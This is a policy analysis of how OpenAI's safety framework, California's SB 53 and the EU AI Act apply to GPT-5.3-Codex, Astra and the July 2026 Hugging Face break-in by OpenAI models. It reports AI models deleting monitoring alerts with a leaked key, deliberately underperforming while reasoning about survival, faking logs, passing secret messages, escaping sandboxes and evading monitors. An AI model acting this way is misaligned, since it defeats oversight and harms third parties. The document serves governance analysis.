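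One simulated attack resembled the danger that the misalignment safeguards address. The model had set off too many security alerts to finish its task. It found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model tried similar methods without success. The model had been told to carry out the attack, so this is not evidence of misalignment, but it shows some ability to defeat monitoring.

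The framework's own definitions create a further problem for OpenAI. Long-range autonomy means being able to take enough actions to cause a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing them. High cyber capability can mean automating an attack from beginning to end, which looks very much like long-range autonomy applied to hacking. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model could automate such an attack. The definitions don't overlap completely, since a model can also rate High for being good at finding vulnerabilities, and an automated attack might be short. Still, it is hard to see how OpenAI could be unsure whether the model could automate an attack and yet confident that it lacked long-range autonomy.

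thezvi argued that OpenAI should have been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking: if it could not rule the ability out, it should have assumed the model had it. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't promised this. Autonomy is only a "research category" in the framework, with no High level of its own, and a company that assumed the worst about every ability it could not measure would need safeguards against all of them. That seems a fair objection in general. It is weaker here, because the appendix asks for tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously, and OpenAI had no robust ones.

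OpenAI added that it had no evidence that the model was inclined to escape or sabotage research. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of covert deception, but also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology. In some cases it did so while reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. This behavior falls well short of an attempt to escape, but a safeguards report would have had to address it.

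If the requirement did apply, OpenAI probably had not met it. The company had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitors reviewed activity after the fact and could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The framework also allows other arguments, such as evidence that the model reliably follows instructions, but OpenAI published none for GPT-5.3-Codex.

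### How a company's own rule became law

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, so a complaint about a broken promise became an allegation of a legal violation. The statute, reproduced by AGORA, requires these frameworks to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including a model circumventing oversight, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards.

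OpenAI also interprets and amends its own framework. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions about safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the chief executive or designee can act without the group. Changes to the framework follow the same process. The board can reverse a decision, but no one outside the company has a role.

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore have added the autonomy condition before it used the model widely, and critics could then have argued only that the new rule was unwise. Instead, OpenAI presented its note as an explanation of what the framework had always meant, rather than as an amendment. If that is right, the law did not require a justification. If the note changed the rule,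 the old wording applied until then, and OpenAI may already have broken the law.

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to the $1 million limit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nolan reported that the total could reach millions of dollars. By comparison, the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $60 million for a company the size of the fictional Harrow. thezvi wrote that avoiding fines on California's scale would not be worth delaying GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day.

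SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption would probably protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied, even if a court disagreed, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

It is also unclear how a court would read the framework. Judges often resolve ambiguous wording in contracts against the drafter, which would hurt OpenAI, but they tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, which would help it. A company's safety framework is neither a contract nor a statute, and California's courts have apparently not yet interpreted one under SB 53.

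The law also rewards vague promises. A developer that had never promised misalignment safeguards could have released the same model without breaking its framework. OpenAI's disclosures hurt it too, because critics drew much of their case from its own account of its tests and their limits. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which can adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. His criticism of OpenAI is reasonable, but other developers may conclude that they should promise less.

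### What happened afterwards

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but private parties cannot enforce the law's other provisions, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The Midas Project could publish its argument and send it to the Attorney General, but could not ask a judge to rule on it.

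The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations or confirm or deny that one existed. Prosecutors have good reasons for such a policy, but here it meant that nobody outside the office could tell whether officials had accepted OpenAI's reading, were still examining it or had never looked at the matter.

As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have sued OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex or announced any finding about it. The office is investigating the company over a separate incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It served a subpoena in late September and continues to monitor the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative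 Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta also said the office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026). Officials could still take up the February allegation, but they have not publicly indicated that they will.

OpenAI promised in the system card to make the autonomy condition more explicit in future versions of the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, still uses the April 2025 definition of Critical and mentions no revision. In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that it had assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. The disputed sentence therefore matters for those models too, and OpenAI's interpretation is the only one in force.

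Meanwhile, customers kept using GPT-5.3-Codex. Four days after the release, OpenAI was extending it to Cursor, GitHub and VS Code, which are widely used programming tools. OpenAI did not pause the model's use or publish a safeguards report on internal use in response to the allegation, and no official ordered an independent test of the model's autonomy. Legislators had removed mandatory audits from the bill, so no auditor was due to examine the question.

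The public learned more than it would have without the system card. Within a week of the release, outsiders had found the disputed wording, compared it with OpenAI's account of its safeguards and got a reply from the company. But they could not get a ruling, the internal safeguards report or the reasoning behind the Safety Advisory Group's judgment.

OpenAI's practice later moved toward what the critics wanted. By August it was monitoring all agentic uses of a more capable model, Astra, including during training, with a system meant to interrupt risky actions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also asked California that month to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of new models during development. If legislators agreed, monitoring would become a statutory duty that a developer could not remove by revising or reinterpreting its own framework.

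## Whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical capability

In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Shortly before, OpenAI had rated one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity capability. Several outside experts thought the break-in showed that the models were Critical, the upper level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level. It did not say whether the experts were right, but within weeks it classified a different model, Astra, as Critical and then released it.

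### What counts as Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Given tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The exploits must be "of all severity levels" and must work in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A hardened system is one that somebody has deliberately secured.
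- It can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

Once a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

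A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the smaller role. In its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the research model as "even more capable" than Sol.

Four days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models had met the definition. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the research model had met it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that on a plain reading, the definition would be met. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

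Yet Johnston, whose group had accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own rules, conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for doubt. He thought a model might have to exploit the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker control over the core of an operating system, and he could not tell whether the July flaws were serious enough. Read strictly, the phrase would also exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws, because it had found no minor ones. OpenAI probably meant "up to and including the most severe", but critics would still need evidence involving the most severe flaws.

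The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a bigger obstacle for the critics. The framework does not specify how many systems are enough or which ones are critical. Hugging Face is very important to AI developers, but it is not a power grid or a hospital. A break-in at one company also does not prove that a model could break into many, so a single incident, however serious, could hardly ever satisfy the first condition.

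The critics' case is stronger on the second condition because it does not require many targets. OpenAI more or less conceded that the targets were hardened when it wrote, in its 26 August technical report on the incident, that autonomous agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

It is harder to judge whether the strategy was novel, because the framework doesn't define the word. Its examples of novel operations include those that use new zero-days. The July attack seems to fit, since OpenAI said the incident made clear that advanced models can exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". OpenAI could reply that exploiting a new flaw doesn't make a strategy new. It wrote in the August report that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

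The models also seem to have had only a general goal. OpenAI had asked them to pass a test, and they chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. But outsiders cannot check this, because the company left its exact instructions out of the August report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The critics therefore have a weak argument under the first condition and a fairly good one under the second, and a model only has to meet one of the two conditions. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". That is true of the first condition, but the second may be much easier to meet than OpenAI intended.

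OpenAI stressed that the models had been running without the safeguards it uses for customers, and that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. This is somewhat reassuring about GPT-5.6 Sol as a product, but it doesn't affect the classification. The framework calls for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, so that safeguards don't hide what the model can do.

### The missing classification

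OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said that the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. On 28 July OpenAI added that, after the review, it would consult its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee "under our Preparedness Framework".

The technical report does not rate either model as High or Critical. It mentions the framework once, when explaining that the Safety Advisory Group oversees it. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, calls the incident a "warning shot" but also gives no rating.

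OpenAI's other statements only imply an answer. On 7 August OpenAI confirmed Sol's High rating. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had not given either of the July models that designation by then. It did not explain why. The Safety Advisory Group may have considered the break-in and decided that it did not meet the definition of Critical, or the group may never have rated the research model.

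Quite possibly, nobody rated the research model, because the framework does not cover every model. It covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and internal agents if they represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI said that only a small number of its staff used the research model. A very capable model could therefore go unrated because the company never planned to release it.

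A Critical rating would have changed little for the research model. On 25 July, the day Nolan's article appeared, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it, and restricted access to the stored copies. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale with its High rating. That rating may well be correct, given Sol's smaller role in the break-in, but OpenAI has not said whether the incident led it to reconsider.

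OpenAI did not monitor the tests closely despite Sol's High rating. The company had systems that scanned a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that an improved version of these systems would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI was much more open about Astra. On 7 August, after several days of tests, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, although a different model from the same family had gained unauthorized access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later.

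Some of the evidence came from automated tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit known flaws. A perfect score shows only that the test has become too easy, and OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra may have remembered some of the flaws from its training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also retired two older tests that it had used to identify High capability because they had become too easy.

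OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra succeeded against both. Its first success against the browser took 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They had Astra try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

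Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. However, both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges, and Irregular did not see Astra break into any fully hardened target.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to justify a lower rating. Both conditions for Critical require hardened targets, and the two sets of testers evidently had different ideas of what counts as hardened. OpenAI also did not say which condition Astra met. Its summary resembles the first condition in saying that Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", but it omits "all severity levels" and the requirement that the systems be critical.

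This seems a sensible way to read the definition, which is presumably about broad and serious hacking ability. But it weakens the best excuse for not rating the July models as Critical. Johnston's doubt about them came from taking "all severity levels" literally. If OpenAI didn't require proof of every level for Astra, it shouldn't require it for the research model.

OpenAI may have had a better reason to treat them differently if Astra is more capable than the other models. It is clearly more capable than Sol, since it succeeded against 10 of 22 targets on one internal test and Sol succeeded against one. But OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable scores for the research model, which worried the critics most.

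### What OpenAI paused

In the framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model. *Path to Astra* and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own accounts, describe narrower pauses. Most of them affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

| Work | What OpenAI did | How long |
|---|---|---|
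| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused it after the July incident | Two weeks |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back | Until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Paused it from 7 August | Case by case; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |
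| Astra work that met the rules, and other small-scale training and tests | Continued | |
| Products for customers | Continued | |

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and it reported that these pauses delayed its research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

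However, the two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about Critical models. OpenAI did not publish the dates of the pause but said it followed the Hugging Face incident, so much of the pause may have come before the 7 August announcement about Astra. OpenAI also restarted its largest run four days before it designated Astra as Critical.

OpenAI can argue that it complied with the wording of the framework. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach that level, the model needs extra safeguards during development, which Astra had from 7 August. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release, so there was no longer a reason to halt.

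On this reading, though, a company can easily avoid the halt. OpenAI decides when it is sure enough to call a model Critical, so it can finish the safeguards before announcing the rating. That may be fine, since the halt is meant to ensure that safeguards are in place. But some Astra training continued between 7 August and 1 September, and the public has only OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards were adequate during those weeks.

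OpenAI does not appear to have published the Critical standard either, although the framework makes the halt depend on it. The framework describes High safeguards in some detail, but for Critical it gives only the instruction to halt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 definition when it released Astra.

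OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards report along with the model and kept the full version internal. The system card includes some uncomfortable findings, including that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient. It may have been right, but without a written standard, outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

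Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve these decisions. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

California's SB 53 might make the promise to halt legally binding, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But in May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets that law and the EU's code of practice. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI could argue that the promise to halt is one of those practices.

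### Classifying a model as a precaution

In February OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, an example of precautionary classification. In August it took this approach only in part, applying its strictest security rules to Astra because the model might be Critical but not halting development on that basis.

The main benefit of a precautionary rating is that safeguards start earlier. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools on 7 August, 25 days before it was confident that the model was Critical. Waiting for certainty would have been especially unwise because models were outgrowing the company's tests almost as fast as it could write them. A precautionary rating also lets a company act before settling what "hardened" means.

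How likely a model must be to be Critical before extra safeguards are justified depends on what they cost and how much harm they would prevent. Suppose Harrow, the fictional developer from earlier sections, has a model that might be Critical. Extra safeguards would cost $500 million, mostly through delay. If the model is Critical, they would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, reducing the expected loss by $1.8 billion. Harrow should then add the safeguards if it thinks the model is more than about 28 percent likely to be Critical. If they instead cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, the threshold would fall to about 6 percent.

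"Cannot rule out" is compatible with either figure. OpenAI has not said how likely it thought it was in early August that Astra was Critical, or what probability would lead it to take precautions. Astra's system card gives numerical thresholds for the biology tests but not for the cybersecurity tests. The framework permits this because OpenAI's ratings reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

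Without a public standard of proof, critics cannot tell whether OpenAI treats similar models alike. OpenAI takes precautions whenever it cannot rule out Critical capability, so it should be able to explain how it ruled this out for a research model that had just broken into another company. OpenAI may have thought that a model it had locked away didn't need a rating, which would be reasonable, but it has not said so.

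Precautionary ratings can also last a long time. In June 2025 OpenAI announced extra safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. In September 2026 it still treated its newest model, Astra, as High in biology only as a precaution, and said laboratory studies might change that conclusion. With the safeguards already in place, the company has little reason to hurry the studies.

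A provisional rating is also easy to misread. On 18 August Forlini reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but in its post that day the company said only that Astra might be.

If the rating is too high, legitimate users needlessly lose access to useful features. Security staff use the same skills as attackers to find and fix flaws, and OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged this would prevent some legitimate defensive work. A few weeks of limited access is probably justified for a model that might enable attacks on many well-protected systems, but the limits are harder to justify if the rating stays provisional for years.

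### Anthropic's precaution and its later policy

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third safety level in its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 requires stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The relevant threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 met this threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for earlier models. It said it would apply the safeguards while it continued to study the question.

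Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, so it was unsure only about ASL-3. If Claude Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3, Anthropic had spent money on unnecessary security and blocked some harmless questions, but it could still sell the model. A mistaken Critical rating would be worse for a company because it could stop its most important project. This difference may explain why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as fully High on inconclusive evidence but applied only some of the consequences of Critical to Astra.

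Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, Axios reported in February 2026. Anthropic argues in its revised policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

That argument is serious, because a pause by the most careful company could let a less careful one take the lead. OpenAI's framework handles this problem differently, by letting the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must disclose the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

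According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Critics who doubt this can no longer cite a promise by Anthropic to pause, as they could cite OpenAI's in July.

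## Models not yet on the market: OpenAI's internal testing and Google's experimental release

Laws often impose duties when a company releases a model or when the model causes harm. Neither trigger works well for a dangerous model that a company is still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and California officials said the company had no duty to report it. An earlier dispute was over what counts as a release. In March 2025, Google let the public use a model it called experimental and published the safety documentation weeks later.

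### California's four kinds of reportable incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours. The statute, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), recognizes four categories of incident:

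| Category | The Hugging Face break-in | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (its learned parameters) without permission, and a person dies or is injured | No injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Far below the required scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | Loss of control, but no injury | No |
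| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and no evaluation was designed to elicit this | Arguable | Disputed |

The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Tern, the largest model made by the invented company Harrow, SB 53 would not require Harrow to report the theft unless somebody was hurt. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Both happened in July, but the damage was too small to meet the definition.

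Only the fourth category could have covered the break-in. That month, Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, found each of the category's elements uncertain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since the models got around its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the models might only have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company could yet tell whether they had tried to hide their actions. Better evidence of deception came in late August from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like an attempt to deceive whoever is monitoring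 them.

The exclusion for evaluations is harder to interpret. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

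The narrower reading fits the wording better. The statute excludes an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. The exclusion is probably meant for cases like a trial KQED described, in which a researcher asked Anthropic's Mythos, then still in development, to get out of a sealed-off computer and send a message. Because escaping was the assigned task, the state would learn little from a report that the model had escaped. Mythos then went further and found a way to the wider internet, which the exclusion might not cover. On KQED's reading, developers would never have to report deception during a safety test under this category, although tests are where they are most likely to run a model without its usual safeguards.

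Arnold and Llerena thought the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. The break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute. They also pointed out that most capability improvements increase the possible consequences of a model's actions, so greater capability alone can't satisfy this element.

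A reasonable reply is that the incident only has to demonstrate a greater risk, without coming close to causing a catastrophe. OpenAI itself concluded afterwards that autonomous agents could successfully attack hardened systems, which is evidence about risk. But the best argument that OpenAI had no duty to report is that the statute gives no way to measure a "material" increase, so a cautious official could reasonably decide that one break-in at a technology company didn't show one.

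Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer often cannot tell whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated. Reporting is supposed to reveal that information, but SB 53 requires a report only if the information already exists.

### What the state decided

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but it doesn't explain which element of the threshold the incident failed to meet.

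Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings about the falsified logs. The office does not appear to have reconsidered since. Its view doesn't bind the Attorney General, who could still argue in court that OpenAI should have reported. But a company has little reason to worry once it learns that the office receiving the reports didn't want one.

New York's and Illinois's laws would not have helped, because they define critical safety incidents exactly as California's does, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but the shorter deadline makes no difference if the incident isn't reportable.

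Another reporting duty in SB 53 covers unreleased models. Every three months, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state may have learned something about OpenAI's research model this way. But developers submit these summaries confidentially, and the duty covers "any" assessment, so a company can reduce what it has to report by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting rules of this kind can discourage careful assessments unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them.

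Speaking about the existing duties at the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He may be right, because SB 1047 had a category for models that act autonomously without a user's request, and it didn't require deception or injury. But an incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI and the state could have had much the same argument about risk.

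### Whether the EU's duties reach a model in testing

Under the EU AI Act, providers of models in the systemic-risk category must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the code of practice for these models, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A break-in can therefore be reportable in Europe even if nobody is hurt. Deadlines range from 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), and companies must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The European dispute is mostly about whether the duty applies before a model's release.

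A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concluded in August that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion in October, but warned that future incidents might not be reportable.

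The mix of models may explain why this incident could be reportable and a similar one might not be. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, was a commercial product by the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the research model that carried out most of it was not. If the research model had acted alone, Küsters's argument would be much stronger. It would be odd for the reporting duty to depend on whether a less capable model had helped.

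The European Commission takes a broad view of its powers. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That makes sense for a model that is eventually sold, because a provider can hardly assess risks properly if it starts on release day. It is less clear that a provider has any duties for a model it never sells.

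Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, separates these two questions and calls the second open. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers much of what companies use internally. For example, a company can put an AI system "into service" by supplying it for its own use in the EU. In Pistillo's reading, the main exceptions are testing before internal use and systems that exist solely for scientific research.

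This argument is less useful for an evaluation that probably took place in the United States than it would be if OpenAI's staff in Europe had been using the research model for ordinary work. Pistillo's broader reading therefore seems to leave out some of the riskiest activity, namely tests in which a company runs a new model with its safeguards off to see what it can do.

Two other arguments might bring the research model within the Act. First, the exclusion for testing doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) pointed out, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But in the Act, that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its models inside a sandbox. Second, the Commission's guidelines treat later versions built on the same main training run as one model. If OpenAI built the research model on the same run as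 a product it was already selling, officials could argue that the research model was already on the market. OpenAI does not appear to have published enough about the research model to settle this.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. The AI Act is product legislation, and its main concepts depend on somebody putting a product on sale.

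### What happened in Brussels

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials on 31 July, both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during tests, had informed the AI Office before the incidents became public. The officials did not say whether the companies had been required to do so.

OpenAI was less consistent about reporting other incidents. Its models had also escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report on the incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Soares said the report was required, but Euractiv noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

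In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other. OpenAI did file a report on that incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, and neither it nor OpenAI explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. Outside researchers discovered the activity, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. A reporting deadline that starts when the company notices an incident does little to ensure prompt reporting in such cases.

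By mid-October, the AI Office had judged that the companies' voluntary information was insufficient and had sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to a November summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

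Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission agrees, the companies will probably rely on the testing exclusion, and a court may eventually have to decide what that exclusion covers.

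The EU has not settled the question, and California has not settled which element was missing. The uncertainty gives companies in Europe a good reason to tell the AI Office, because a company that stays silent risks a large fine if its reading of the Act turns out to be wrong, whereas officials in California said there was no duty.

### What filled the gap in California

Californians learned about the break-in because the companies chose to disclose it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, then gave METR and Redwood Research limited access to investigate. The investigators covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked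 or how effectively the company had responded, both of which a regulator would want to know.

The Attorney General's investigation could go further, because a subpoena can force OpenAI to hand over records it would rather not share. The investigation would most likely rest on consumer-protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices whether or not an incident fits SB 53's categories. OpenAI's public statements about safety might matter under that law. But such an investigation starts after the damage, has no fixed deadline and need not produce a public account. Other states have taken similar steps. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told the company to preserve documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

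On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as those involving conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information.

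The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits this definition. The takeover of the German wiki probably doesn't, since no confidential information seems to have been at stake. The incident on 19 July, when a model from the Astra family got into OpenAI's own systems, doesn't fit either, because OpenAI isn't a third party. But a sandbox escape shows that the controls failed even if the model gets no further than its developer's network, and it may be more useful to hear about that early than after the next model has reached another company. OpenAI's proposal would have covered the incident that embarrassed it in July, but not several others that should also worry regulators.

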